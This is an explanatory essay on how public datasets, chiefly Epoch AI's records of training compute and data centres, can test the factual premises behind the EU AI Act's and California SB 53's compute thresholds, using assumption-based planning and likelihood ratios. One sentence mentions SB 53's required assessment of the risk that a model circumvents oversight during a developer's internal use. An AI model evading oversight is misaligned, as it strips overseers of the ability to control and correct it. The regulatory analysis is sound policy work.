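# Public datasets and scientific panels as sources of evidence against the assumptions behind AI rules

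## What a regulatory premise is and what counts as evidence against it

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, has been in force since August 2024. Part of it covers general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and which companies can build into many products. The heaviest duties fall on providers of models with systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models. To help identify these models, Article 51(2) presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities" when its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, according to the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 51* page. A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one elementary calculation such as an addition, and the total used to train a model is its training compute.

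The 10^25 FLOP threshold in Article 51(2) stands for high-impact capabilities, which the Act's preamble defines as those that equal or surpass the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models (*Recital 111*, in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy). The threshold therefore works only if the models above it are, for the most part, the most capable ones and the models below it are not. Lawmakers could have been wrong about this in 2024, or right in 2024 and wrong by 2027.

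A *regulatory premise* is a factual claim about AI that must be true for a rule to work as intended. A rule stays in force even if its premise is false. Article 51(2) of the EU AI Act, for example, would still bind providers, but it would pick out the wrong models. Not every number in an AI law is a premise. California's main statute on advanced AI counts a risk as catastrophic if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than a billion dollars' worth of property, in a single incident. No dataset could refute those thresholds, because they express a choice about how much harm warrants special rules.

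Much of the evidence on regulatory premises is public. Epoch AI, a research institute, keeps records of models and their training compute, and Stanford University publishes the AI Index. An international group of scientists writes the International AI Safety Report and short Key Updates between editions. The United Nations and the European Union each have a scientific panel on AI. The EU panel can send a *qualified alert*, a formal, reasoned warning about a particular model, to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models.

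### Five premises and who may revise them

The test cases are two laws, the AI Act and the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025). The governor approved the California bill in September 2025. It applies to "frontier models", defined as broad, general models trained with more than 10^26 operations.

| Premise | What has to be true | Where the law relies on it | Who can change that provision |
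|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Training compute above a fixed number identifies the models with the most dangerous capabilities | AI Act, Article 51(2); SB 53's definition of a frontier model | The Commission, by delegated act; the California Legislature |
| Pace | AI changes slowly enough for rules reviewed every few years to stay apt between reviews | AI Act, Article 112 | The European Parliament and the Council |
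| Market-entry | Duties tied to placing a model on the market arrive in time to catch the risk | AI Act, Article 2 | The European Parliament and the Council |
| Testing | Tests run before release reveal a model's dangerous capabilities and tendencies | SB 53's transparency reports; AI Act, Article 55 | The California Legislature; the European Parliament and the Council |
| Safeguard | Protections judged adequate at release go on working afterwards | SB 53's review of mitigations before deployment; AI Act, Article 55 | The California Legislature; the European Parliament and the Council |

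The compute premise has the most detailed procedures for correction. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) explains that a provider whose model exceeds the compute threshold may contest the presumption of systemic risk by showing, from the model's actual capabilities, that it poses none. The Commission may also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after a qualified alert. It then weighs criteria that include benchmark results, the model's autonomy and its reach, which Mishcon de Reya's copy of the Act's Annex XIII sets at 10,000 registered business users. The first procedure is more likely to be used, because a company that the rule wrongly catches has reason to complain, while the maker of a dangerous model that the rule misses has none. Outside evidence is therefore most useful when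 the rule misses a dangerous model.

Article 51(3) directs the Commission to amend the threshold "when necessary" for it to reflect the state of the art. The Commission does this by delegated act, a measure it adopts under a power given to it by the legislators. The article lists two developments that could make an amendment necessary, better algorithms and more efficient hardware, but it sets no date and does not specify how much algorithmic progress would oblige the Commission to act.

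In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus, which left Article 51(3) unchanged but restated the terms of the Commission's power to adopt delegated acts under it. Under the final text (Council of the European Union, 2026), the Commission holds this power for five years from 1 August 2024, and the period renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects. Parliament and the Council have three months to object to each delegated act, and either may extend that period by another three. A new threshold can therefore take up to six months to come into force after the Commission decides on it.

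The pace premise is built into the Act's review schedule. The Omnibus amended Articles 111 and 113 but not Article 112, so the dates on the European Commission's *Article 112* page still hold. Once a year the Commission checks the lists of high-risk uses in Annex III and prohibited practices in Article 5. By 2 August 2028, and every four years after that, it reports on whether to extend the headings in Annex III, on transparency duties and on how well supervision works. By 2 August 2029, and every four years after that, it reviews the Act as a whole, and by 2 August 2031 it assesses enforcement. The annual check does not cover the compute threshold, and unless the Commission acts under Article 51(3), the threshold set in 2024 will have its first scheduled review in 2029.

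Lawmakers can act before a scheduled review, and they have. The Omnibus added a ban on AI systems that generate sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. Osborne Clarke's *Changes made in the AI Act proposed by European Commission* (2026) dates the proposal to 19 November 2025, and the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives 27 July 2026 as the day the package entered into force, a little over eight months later. The need to close this gap two years before the first four-yearly report is mild evidence against the pace premise. But legislators closed it without waiting for a review date, which makes the consequences less serious if the premise is false.

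Article 2 contains the market-entry premise. The Act applies to providers "placing on the market general-purpose AI models in the Union" (quoted in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Models in research, development or prototyping fall outside it until they reach the market, according to *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. A company that ran a powerful model only internally, for its own research, could do harm before the duties began. The Commission has no power here like the one in Article 51(3), because the Omnibus text lists every provision that the Commission may adjust by delegated act, and the list includes neither the market-entry rule nor the duties in Article 55. Of the five premises, only the compute premise has a provision that EU officials can correct without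 a new law.

California relies less on market entry. SB 53 requires large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, to assess the catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. They send a summary to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they set. The statute exempts these summaries from the state's public records law, so the public does not get to read them.

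SB 53 is more explicit about its assumptions on testing and safeguards. Before or when deploying a new frontier model, a large developer must publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, and state how far outside evaluators took part. It must also describe how it reviews the adequacy of its protections when deciding to deploy. The developer must publish new assessments only when it deploys a new or substantially modified model. If users learn to defeat the protections of an unchanged model, that does not trigger this duty, although the developer must still review its general safety framework at least once a year. EU lawmakers had doubts about the testing premise from the start. Recital 111 acknowledges that people may understand a model's full range of capabilities better after it has reached the market.

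SB 53 also requires California's Department of Technology to assess recent evidence and recommend whether to update the terms "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. The Legislature decides whether to make the changes. The Department must consider, among other factors, whether someone other than the developer can verify that a model falls under the definition. The Legislature acknowledges in the statute's findings that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, in which case the compute premise would no longer hold.

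### Where the idea of watching assumptions comes from

Well before anyone regulated AI, planners were writing down their assumptions and watching for signs that those assumptions were failing. RAND, an American non-profit research institute, developed the method for the US Army around the end of the Cold War. The Army was trying to plan up to 30 years ahead by projecting trends forward, and the collapse of the Soviet Union had just shown how wrong a single projection could be. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) proposed starting instead from what planners could know for certain, which was what their existing plan assumed.

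Their procedure has five steps. Planners first identify the plan's important assumptions, meaning those whose negation would lead to significant changes in the plan. They then work out which of these a plausible event could break within the period of the plan. For each vulnerable assumption they define *signposts*, events or thresholds that clearly indicate a change in its vulnerability. Next they choose shaping actions to keep the assumption true, or to make it fail if failure would be welcome. Finally, they choose hedging actions to prepare the organisation in case the assumption fails. Dewar calls important assumptions "load-bearing" in his later book on the method, *Assumption-Based Planning*.

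Royal Dutch/Shell's planning for the Troll gas field in the North Atlantic shows what a good signpost looks like. The company was considering a platform there that would cost several billion dollars, and the case for building it assumed that gas prices would stay where they had been for nearly ten years. European governments had informally agreed to leave no more than 35 per cent of their oil and gas markets to the Soviet Union. Shell's planners saw that if relations with Moscow improved, the governments might drop this limit and let in cheap Soviet gas. The signposts Shell needed were therefore signs of a political thaw, because a planner who watched only the price would have learned that the assumption had failed after the platform was built.

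Signposts can be ambiguous or false, according to Dewar and colleagues. As an example of ambiguity, the Army's planners could not find a single event that would show the United Nations taking over America's role as the world's policeman. One UN intervention would not settle it, and neither would three out of four. The best they could do was collect instances for and against and judge them together. A signpost may be false because someone stands to gain by sending a misleading signal. This risk applies to AI rules, because a developer knows its own training compute far better than any outsider and may face more duties if the figure is high. California's criterion of external verifiability addresses the same problem.

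The engineer Nancy Leveson applied this military planning method to industrial safety in *A Systems Approach to Risk Management Through Leading Safety Indicators* (2015). When engineers certify a plant or an aircraft as safe, they rely on assumptions about how people will operate it, how its parts will age and what will surround it. Leveson defines a *leading indicator* as a warning sign that one of these assumptions has failed, or is becoming dangerously weak, while there is still time to prevent an accident. She wants a leading indicator programme to catch both assumptions that were wrong from the start and those that have become wrong since, a distinction that matters equally for laws.

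Dewar and colleagues at RAND let planners with too many assumptions on their list drop the least risky, where risk is roughly an assumption's importance multiplied by its chance of failing. Leveson distrusts estimates of that chance and would sort assumptions only by whether they could fail during the system's lifetime. The Boeing 787 is one good example in her favor. It went into service with a lithium-ion battery problem that was estimated to occur once in 10 million flight hours, and the problem occurred twice in the first 52,000. Under her rule, all five premises should be monitored, since each could plausibly fail while its law is in force.

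Neither author offers much proof that the method works. Dewar and colleagues say that nothing done in the short term could prove it, and they rely instead on planners having found it useful. The method does require planners to decide in advance which event would count against a plan, a requirement that AI law mostly lacks.

### From a premise to a value that would count against it

For the compute premise, the chain has four links. The first is the premise that training compute above a fixed number identifies the models with the most dangerous capabilities, which is too general to check directly. The second is an *observable*, something that would happen in the world if the premise were false. There are at least two candidates. A developer might train a model on less than 10^25 FLOP that matches the strongest models of its day, or developers might train many models past 10^25 FLOP that fall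 well short of the strongest.

An observable becomes usable once it has an *indicator*, a measured quantity that provides evidence about whether the premise is true. If the observable is a capable model trained with little compute, a reasonable indicator is the number of models trained with less than 10^25 FLOP whose score on a broad set of capability tests is within a stated distance of the best score at that date. Epoch AI publishes estimates of training compute and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines each model's results on many benchmarks into a single score.

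Someone then has to decide what value would count against the premise, preferably before seeing the data. Suppose a regulator requires two such models from different developers, with the whole range of each compute estimate below the threshold. If an estimate could be off by a factor of three in either direction, a model put at 6 × 10^24 FLOP might have taken anywhere from 2 × 10^24 to 1.8 × 10^25, a range that crosses the threshold. A model put at 2 × 10^24 would be under it even at the top of its range. Requiring two developers guards against the possibility that one company trained its model on the test questions, deliberately or not.

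Detecting the opposite failure requires a different indicator, such as the share of models above 10^25 FLOP that score far below the leader. This share tends to rise because the Act defines high-impact capabilities relative to the most advanced models, which keep improving, while the threshold is fixed. A model that led the field in 2024 will still be above 10^25 FLOP years later, when it may be well behind.

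Together, the two indicators show whether the threshold is set at the wrong level or the premise itself is wrong. If many weak models are above the threshold and no strong ones are below it, the Commission can raise the threshold and keep the premise. If strong models are below it and no weak ones are above it, lowering the threshold would be enough. If both problems occur, no threshold will sort the models correctly, and compute is no longer a good sign of capability. Article 51(3) lets the Commission amend the threshold and add benchmarks and other indicators alongside it, which might be enough. The two laws already set different thresholds. A model trained on 3 × 10^25 FLOP falls under the EU's presumption but well outside California's definition of a frontier model.

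### How far a finding should move belief

Suppose one of these findings turns up. It will hardly ever be conclusive, and people who already trust or distrust the rule will be tempted to read it their own way. The *likelihood ratio* gives them a common procedure. It compares how probable the finding would be if the premise were true with how probable it would be if the premise were false, and it multiplies the odds that a person gave the premise beforehand:

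odds after the finding = odds before × (probability of the finding if the premise is true ÷ probability of the finding if it is false)

Suppose a regulator is 80 per cent confident in the compute premise, which is odds of 4:1. A model below the threshold then scores near the top, and the regulator judges this finding five times likelier if the premise is false than if it is true. The likelihood ratio is therefore one fifth, so the odds fall to 0.8:1 and confidence falls to 0.8 ÷ 1.8, or about 44 per cent.

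The result depends on the figure of five, which is not fifty because the finding could have arisen even if the premise were sound. The compute estimate might be wrong, the model might have seen the test questions in training, or the test might reward skills that have little to do with danger. The more of these explanations someone can rule out, the higher the figure. A second finding of the same strength from independent evidence would reduce confidence in the premise to about 14 per cent, but one that relied on the same doubtful compute estimate would barely change it. Evidence can also support the premise. After the first finding alone, evidence twice as likely if the premise is true as if it is false would raise confidence back to about 62 per cent.

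Leveson would object that numbers like these are guesses made to look rigorous. That is a fair objection to reporting 44 per cent as a measurement, but it is weaker against the comparison, because the direction and rough size of the change hold up under a good deal of error. If two regulators both start at 80 per cent confidence, and one puts the likelihood ratio at two and the other at ten, they end at 67 and 29 per cent, and both have reason to order a closer look. The starting point matters as much. Someone who began at 95 per cent would still be at 79 after the same finding, so two honest people can agree about the evidence and disagree about the rule, and it helps to know which they are arguing about.

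Occasionally the evidence rules this out. If battery failures on the 787 came independently and at the assumed rate, the chance of exactly two in 52,000 hours was about 1 in 74,000. If the true rate was one in 100,000 hours, the chance was about 8 per cent, roughly 6,000 times higher. Engineers could reach such a clear conclusion because someone had committed to a failure rate. AI laws do not state how often their premises may fail, so the evidence against those premises will usually be weaker.

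### When no finding turns up

The same arithmetic applies when a source reports nothing against a premise, a result people misread more often. It supports the premise only to the extent that the source would have reported something if the premise were false. Suppose, for simplicity, that a source never raises a false alarm. The regulator who began at 80 per cent should then move as follows.

| Chance that the source would have caught a failure | Confidence after it reports nothing |
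|---|---|
| 0% | 80% |
| 30% | 85% |
| 60% | 91% |
| 90% | 98% |

In the top row, nothing has changed. A public table of released models could not contain a dangerous model that a company uses only internally, so the absence of dangerous models from the table is no evidence for the market-entry premise. Leveson gives an industrial example from the Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, where a release of toxic gas in 1984 became one of the worst industrial accidents in history. Managers had switched off the refrigeration that kept the chemical cool, then raised the threshold of the high-temperature alarm to match. After that, operators could no longer tell from a silent alarm whether the tank was cool.

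Three properties determine how much weight to give a source's findings or its lack of findings. *Coverage* is the share of the relevant models, developers and risks that the source records. SB 53, for example, requires developers to report critical safety incidents involving frontier models but only encourages reports for other models. If the 10^26 threshold is too high, the incidents that would show this will involve models below it, and nobody has to report those. The state's incident file could contain none of them for years, and that would not support the compute premise.

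*Lag* is the time an event takes to appear in a source or reach a regulator. One event can have several lags. A developer that discovers a critical safety incident in February 2027 must tell the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The Legislature may hear sooner if officials choose to pass the report on. Otherwise, it learns of the incident in anonymised form from an annual report, next due at the start of 2028. Until a source has had time to record a failure, its absence there belongs in the top row of the table, however good the source's coverage.

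*Measurement validity* is the degree to which an indicator measures the thing it is used to stand for. Just before NASA lost the space shuttle Columbia, the shuttle programme was collecting 600 metrics a month, but Leveson reports that none of them helped to predict the loss. The weak point in the compute premise is the step from capability to danger. A score built from tests of mathematics and programming may closely track a model's general ability but be a poor measure of whether it could help someone make a weapon. A model below the threshold with a middling score could therefore be dangerous in that respect without changing the indicator.

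## Epoch AI's records of models, training compute and data centres

Both indicators proposed for the compute premise require a training-compute figure for every model, but the companies with the strongest models rarely publish one. Outsiders usually turn to Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute founded in 2021, for these figures. The Stanford AI Index also uses its data.

Epoch AI depends on grants, mostly from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder that has given it about $47.8 million since June 2022, nearly half of that in October 2026. This is about 95 per cent of the donations for which Epoch AI publishes an amount. The institute also works under contract for companies whose models it measures, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, and in 2026 it consulted for the EU AI Office. It holds some semiconductor and AI stocks. It does not lobby or recommend policies, though it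 does describe their consequences, such as how many developers a threshold would cover. Of these ties, the contracts with developers most need watching, because a developer near a threshold would prefer a low estimate. The best protection is that the institute publishes its working for many entries, so anyone can check the calculations.

### What the records contain

The main database covers models from 1950 to the present. Epoch AI runs an automated search for new models every week, and staff add others by hand. The downloadable file updates daily, according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (2025). By November 2026 it held 3,731 models, 186 more than in mid-June. To be included, a model need only be reliably documented, learn from data and have actually been trained. People arguing about regulation mostly use narrower sets of records.

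| Record | What gets in | Size in November 2026 | How current |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notable models | Any one of: over 5,000 citations, high training cost, over a million monthly users, best performance of its day, historical significance | 1,128 | Prominent models within days or two weeks, others sometimes after months |
| Large-scale models | Training compute of 10^23 FLOP or more, known or possible | 521 | As above |
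| Models above 10^25 FLOP | An estimate, or strong grounds for one, above the EU threshold | 33, plus 22 doubtful cases | No model from 2026 |
| Chip clusters | For systems after 2024, computing power equal to 1,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips | Over 500 | Retired in favour of the data-centre records |
| Data centres | Mostly sites that opened in 2024 or later or are under construction, largest first | 96 | In use, with coverage outside the United States growing |

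Epoch AI's definitions have changed over time. Its documentation sets the threshold at 5,000 citations for a paper to make a model notable, while its database page still lists 1,000. One description of the database defines a "frontier" model as one of the ten largest by training compute at its release, and another as one of the five largest. Counts of frontier models over several years therefore depend on which definition was used.

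Epoch AI promises to add entries for major releases within two weeks, but an entry may have no compute figure. By its count, only 1,429 of the 3,731 models, or 38 per cent, have that figure.

### Estimating training compute from outside

If a developer reports its training compute, the institute records that number. Otherwise it prefers to count the operations. A language model reads its training text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For each token, a dense model, meaning one that uses all its parameters every time, performs about two operations per parameter on the forward pass, when it makes its prediction. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters, costs about twice as much again. So each parameter takes about six operations per token, and:

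training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token counts each time the model reads it. Some newer models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and only those parameters count.

Where the developer withholds the size of the model or its data, the hardware offers another route:

training compute ≈ number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of its peak speed that a chip achieves in practice, after delays in memory and networking. Epoch AI puts it at about 30 to 50 per cent for large training runs. Meta documented Llama 2-70B unusually well, so its training compute can be estimated in two ways. Counting operations gives 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP, and 1.72 million chip-hours at 40 per cent utilisation give 7.7 × 10^23 FLOP, which is within 10 per cent of the first estimate.

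Such agreement requires the developer to disclose nearly everything. An outsider who knows only that a company trained a model on 5,000 H100 chips, each with a peak speed of 9.9 × 10^14 FLOP per second, has to guess the utilisation and the length of the run. If utilisation was 35 per cent and the run lasted 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds, the total is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, just over the EU threshold. The table shows the total, in units of 10^25 FLOP, for other plausible guesses.

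| Utilisation | 60 days | 90 days | 120 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.64 | 0.96 | 1.28 |
| 35% | 0.90 | 1.35 | 1.80 |
| 50% | 1.28 | 1.92 | 2.57 |

The estimates of training compute vary fourfold, from 6.4 × 10^24 to 2.6 × 10^25 floating-point operations, and the threshold of 10^25 falls within that range. At 35 per cent utilisation, the training run passes the threshold on its 67th day, so an outsider who has heard only that training took "a few months" cannot tell whether the model falls under the presumption of systemic risk.

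The number format can matter as much. The H100's peak speed is 9.9 × 10^14 FLOP per second for 16-bit numbers and twice that for 8-bit numbers. Epoch AI believes that most frontier training runs now use 8-bit numbers, and it counts an operation in either format as one FLOP. A wrong guess about the format therefore doubles or halves the estimate. Few of these inputs are public. The database has the number of chips for 23 per cent of its models, the training time for 15 per cent and the utilisation for 2 per cent.

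For many closed models, the institute falls back on estimating training compute from benchmark scores. Its researchers take models whose training compute they know, fit a curve relating compute to the score on each benchmark, and use the curves to estimate an undisclosed model's compute from its scores. They tested the method by hiding the known figures and re-estimating them, and the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Two of the errors put models above the EU threshold that were actually below it. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B took 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP but was estimated at 1.5 × 10^25, and a Llama 3 model took 6.3 × 10^24 but was estimated at 2.0 × 10^25.

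Estimates of training compute inferred from benchmark scores also cannot test the premise that capability rises with compute, because they assume it and will fit it whether or not it is true. Epoch AI warns users to leave these estimates out of any study of how compute relates to benchmark scores.

In June 2024 Epoch AI redefined the confidence labels on its records as 90 per cent intervals, so the true value should lie within the stated factor of the estimate nine times out of ten. Users can therefore work out how far an estimate must be from 10^25 FLOP for its whole range to fall on one side.

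| Label | True value lies within | Whole range below 10^25 if the estimate is under | Whole range above 10^25 if the estimate is over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | a factor of 3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 3 × 10^25 |
| Likely | a factor of 10 | 10^24 | 10^26 |
| Speculative | a factor of 31 | 3.2 × 10^23 | 3.1 × 10^26 |

Epoch AI's documentation gives its GPT-4 figure as an example of a speculative estimate, because it depends on second-hand reports about the hardware and the length of training. The central estimate is 2.1 × 10^25 operations, which is why people call 10^25 "GPT-4 scale", but the uncertainty is a factor of 31 either way, so the range is 7 × 10^23 to 6.5 × 10^26.

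### Which models lack a good estimate

The list of models above 10^25 FLOP is the closest thing to a public register of the models the EU threshold should cover. Epoch AI reviewed every recent release from companies with enough hardware for very large training runs. To find large models from lesser-known developers, it searched leaderboards for scores at least as good as those of the weaker models known to exceed the threshold. This search would miss a model that took more than 10^25 FLOP but performed badly, so the list probably contains too few weak models, which makes it less reliable for testing the compute premise.

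Of the 33 models, nine have an estimate rated high-precision, 14 low-precision and ten speculative, and eight of the speculative ones have no number. No model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google has a high-precision estimate. The nine high-precision estimates are for models from Meta, Nvidia, xAI, Inflection and three Chinese companies, which disclosed either their compute or enough detail to calculate it. If "high-precision" means the same as "Confident", only Llama 3.1-405B, Llama 4 Behemoth and Grok-3 stay above the threshold across their whole range, and the low end of Grok-2's range is exactly on it. The other models are probably above it too, but an official who had to defend the list in court would have thin evidence for most of them.

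There is even less information for 2026, since the list stops in mid-2025. It omits GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index in September 2026. That month, Epoch AI's summary of its findings still listed Grok 4, from July 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The summary also estimates that frontier training compute grows about fivefold a year. At that rate, the record would have reached about 3 × 10^27 FLOP in those 14 months.

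Developers may have stopped increasing the size of their largest training runs, or they may have done larger runs and disclosed too little for anyone to estimate them. The summary may also have been out of date. The records cannot show which explanation is correct, although each has different implications for the law.

Epoch AI's records cover Chinese models better than Chinese hardware. The researchers checked two leaderboards of Chinese models, and four Chinese models made the list, three with high-precision estimates. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the paper behind the cluster records, put the United States at about three-quarters of the computing power it recorded and China at 15 per cent. But the cluster dataset covered only 10 to 20 per cent of the world total, and for China it gives rounded numbers without names. Epoch AI concealed the details after reports that attention from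 American think tanks had made Chinese organisations less open.

Smuggling adds to the uncertainty. Epoch AI estimates in *Our latest work* that chips with the combined computing power of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s had reached China illegally by the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all the computing power in China.

The records omit models that companies never announce. The institute's researchers think that the largest models of any period will usually become public, while smaller ones may not. That is plausible for companies that sell access to their models, but it is a judgement that the database could not disprove.

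### What satellite images and permits can show

Data centres are harder to hide than models. Epoch AI's analysts distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse by looking in satellite images for a combination of cooling equipment, rows of backup diesel generators and an electrical substation. Free images from the Sentinel-2 satellite show when builders clear the land and put up roofs, and sharper commercial images show the number of fans on each cooling unit.

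The fans matter because almost all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat. The analysts use the type, size and number of cooling units to estimate how much heat the site can remove, and from that its *IT power*, the power available to the computing equipment. They then work out which chips the owner was probably buying at the time and how many that power could run. At a Google site in Omaha, Nebraska, they counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly the figure in a permit.

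Permits help check Epoch AI's estimates of data centre power. In the United States a data centre normally needs an air-quality permit for its diesel generators, and the application gives their number and capacity, sometimes with blueprints. However, some operators install less backup power than the site uses, and plans change after approval. Satellite images can also mislead. Epoch AI's cooling-tower model gave 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft building in Wisconsin, far too much for its size, because the analysts had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. Some of Amazon's data centres show no cooling equipment from above. With those cases understood, Epoch AI expects its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80 per cent of the time, a much narrower margin than for most of its estimates of training compute.

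In November 2026 the 96 data centres in Epoch AI's records had a combined 15.1 gigawatts of IT power. Epoch AI estimates that they held 46 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity in early December, with a range of 30 to 79 per cent. The largest by computing power, Colossus 2 in Memphis, had the equivalent of 1.1 million H100s. Training one model on all of it at 35 per cent utilisation would pass 10^25 FLOP in under four hours and reach about 6 × 10^27 in 90 days, twelve times the Grok 4 figure.

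This sets an upper limit on what a company could have done at the site. Nobody can tell from above what it actually did, because chips that train a model look the same as chips that answer users' questions. The owner may also not be the user. Epoch AI lists the neighbouring Colossus 1 as owned by SpaceXAI and used by Anthropic. Developers often keep such rental agreements secret.

The ceiling is also of no use near the EU threshold. By the institute's ratios, the 5,000 H100s in the worked example would draw about 7 megawatts with their servers and networking, and its analysts admit that they miss many sites under 100 megawatts. A company could train a model past 10^25 FLOP in a building too small for anyone to think of photographing. These records therefore help with the very largest runs but provide little evidence about the runs that matter for judging whether the threshold is in the right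 place.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends using satellite images to independently verify compliance with future AI agreements. Its author worked on the data-centre records, so the paper doesn't independently confirm their accuracy, but its argument holds for agreements that limit how much a country builds.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI use, whoever owns the chips. The estimates include computing for research, so in principle they could reveal a company using far more than its published models explain. In practice that gap is always large. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, only about 10 per cent of it on the final training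 runs of models it released. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and other research, among which a powerful unreleased model would be hard to identify.

### The compute premise against these records

For the first indicator, strong models trained below 10^25 FLOP, the most cited candidate is R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. DeepSeek reported scores close to those of OpenAI's o1 on several mathematics and programming tests. R1 is a further-trained version of DeepSeek's V3. DeepSeek reported that V3 activates 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Multiplying these two numbers together and then by six gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. If that counts as a Confident estimate, the top of its range is 9.9 × 10^24, just under the EU threshold. These figures exclude the further training that turned V3 into R1.

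Epoch AI thinks OpenAI's small reasoning models, o1-mini, o3-mini and o4-mini, probably took less than 10^25 FLOP to train, but it infers this from their size and gives no figure. The earlier standard requires two models from different developers. One model passes narrowly, but OpenAI's models can't serve as the second without a compute figure.

That evidence counts against the premise but is not decisive. A regulator who was 80 per cent confident in the premise, and who thought the R1 case three times as likely if the premise were false, would end up about 57 per cent confident. That ratio should not be much higher than three, because scores on mathematics and programming are only loosely connected with danger and the developer reported them itself.

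The direction of the second indicator, the share of weak models above the threshold, is clear, though nobody has an exact figure. The list includes Inflection-2, from 2023, at 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP and a model from the oil company Aramco at 1.1 × 10^25. Training Grok 4 took about fifty times the threshold. The share probably looks lower than it is because the search for large models favoured those with good scores.

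People making this argument often cite GPT-5 next. The institute's analysts concluded in 2025 that it had probably taken less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released a few months earlier. According to *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the AI news publication Transformer, companies were reportedly no longer getting enough from ever larger runs of pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns from text, and many observers found GPT-4.5 disappointing.

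A stronger model can take less compute to train than its predecessor. This refutes the claim that the leading models can be ranked by compute, but the compute premise does not depend on that claim. It depends on GPT-5 being above the threshold, and the finding does not place GPT-5 below it.

Three changes in how companies build models could do more damage, and each affects the count in its own way.

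In *distillation*, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, so the small model gains abilities that came from the larger model's compute. Recital 111 of the AI Act partly covers this by counting the compute used to generate synthetic data towards a model's total. Public estimates based on parameters and tokens count only the small model's own training run, so they will tend to miss distilled models that the law would include. More generally, a competitor who has learned from the leaders what works can skip the experiments and reproduce the result for a fraction of the original cost.

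*Reinforcement learning* trains a model further after pre-training by rewarding good answers. Recital 111 counts fine-tuning, so a developer's own compute total should include reinforcement learning, but public totals seldom do. Epoch AI's database has a separate column for fine-tuning compute, which is filled in for only 7 per cent of entries.

With *inference-time compute*, a finished model works longer on each question and gives better answers. This compute is not part of the training total, however that total is counted. Epoch AI did not try to estimate the training compute of o1, o3 or Gemini 2.5 Pro from their benchmark scores, because the models' heavy use of compute at run time makes those scores an unreliable guide to training compute. A law that infers capability from training compute has the same difficulty. The problem is smaller for a threshold than for an estimate, since a reasoning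 model built on a large base model still exceeds the threshold.

The researchers found no publicly disclosed biology models above 10^25 FLOP. A specialised biological model could help someone design a pathogen even if its training compute were orders of magnitude below any threshold in force. The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models would not cover such a model anyway, so this counts more against the common premise that dangerous models require a lot of training compute than against Article 51(2).

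### The argument over compute thresholds

The case for thresholds was strongest in 2024, when larger training runs were still fairly regularly producing better models. Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) defended compute as a first filter because a developer can calculate a run's compute before it starts, an outsider can in principle check it, and neither has to test the model. They recommended using compute to select models for closer examination, then choosing safeguards based on that examination. They advised counting only pre-training compute, since the known relationships between scale and performance apply to that phase and regulators could not practically re-measure a model after every round of fine-tuning.

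The computer scientist Sara Hooker took the other side that year in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*. She argued that the relation between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, and that nobody can predict well which abilities will appear at which scale. No model then in use had reached the 10^26 threshold in President Biden's executive order on AI, so the rule addressed a hypothetical risk and ignored the harms of models people were already using. She wanted thresholds that change as the field does and include other measures of risk.

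Hooker's point that no model met the American threshold stopped being true in February 2025, when xAI released Grok-3, trained with an estimated 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP. Her main claim, that the relation would shift, seems stronger since GPT-5 and R1. Heim and Koessler's proposal to use compute as a filter has held up better than their advice on what to count. If companies put a growing share of their training compute into reinforcement learning, a rule that ignores it will measure less and less of what makes a model capable, and the EU was right to count more broadly, even though outsiders cannot reproduce the totals.

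Later work has mostly forecast how many models will exceed compute thresholds. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecast between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP, California's threshold, by the start of 2027. For 2030 it projected 235 if past trends continued, 61 if investment stalled and 528 in a boom. These projections count notable models with a new training run, and for thresholds far below the frontier the true number could be four times higher. The 2027 projection is nearly due, but the records contain too few estimates for 2026 models to check it.

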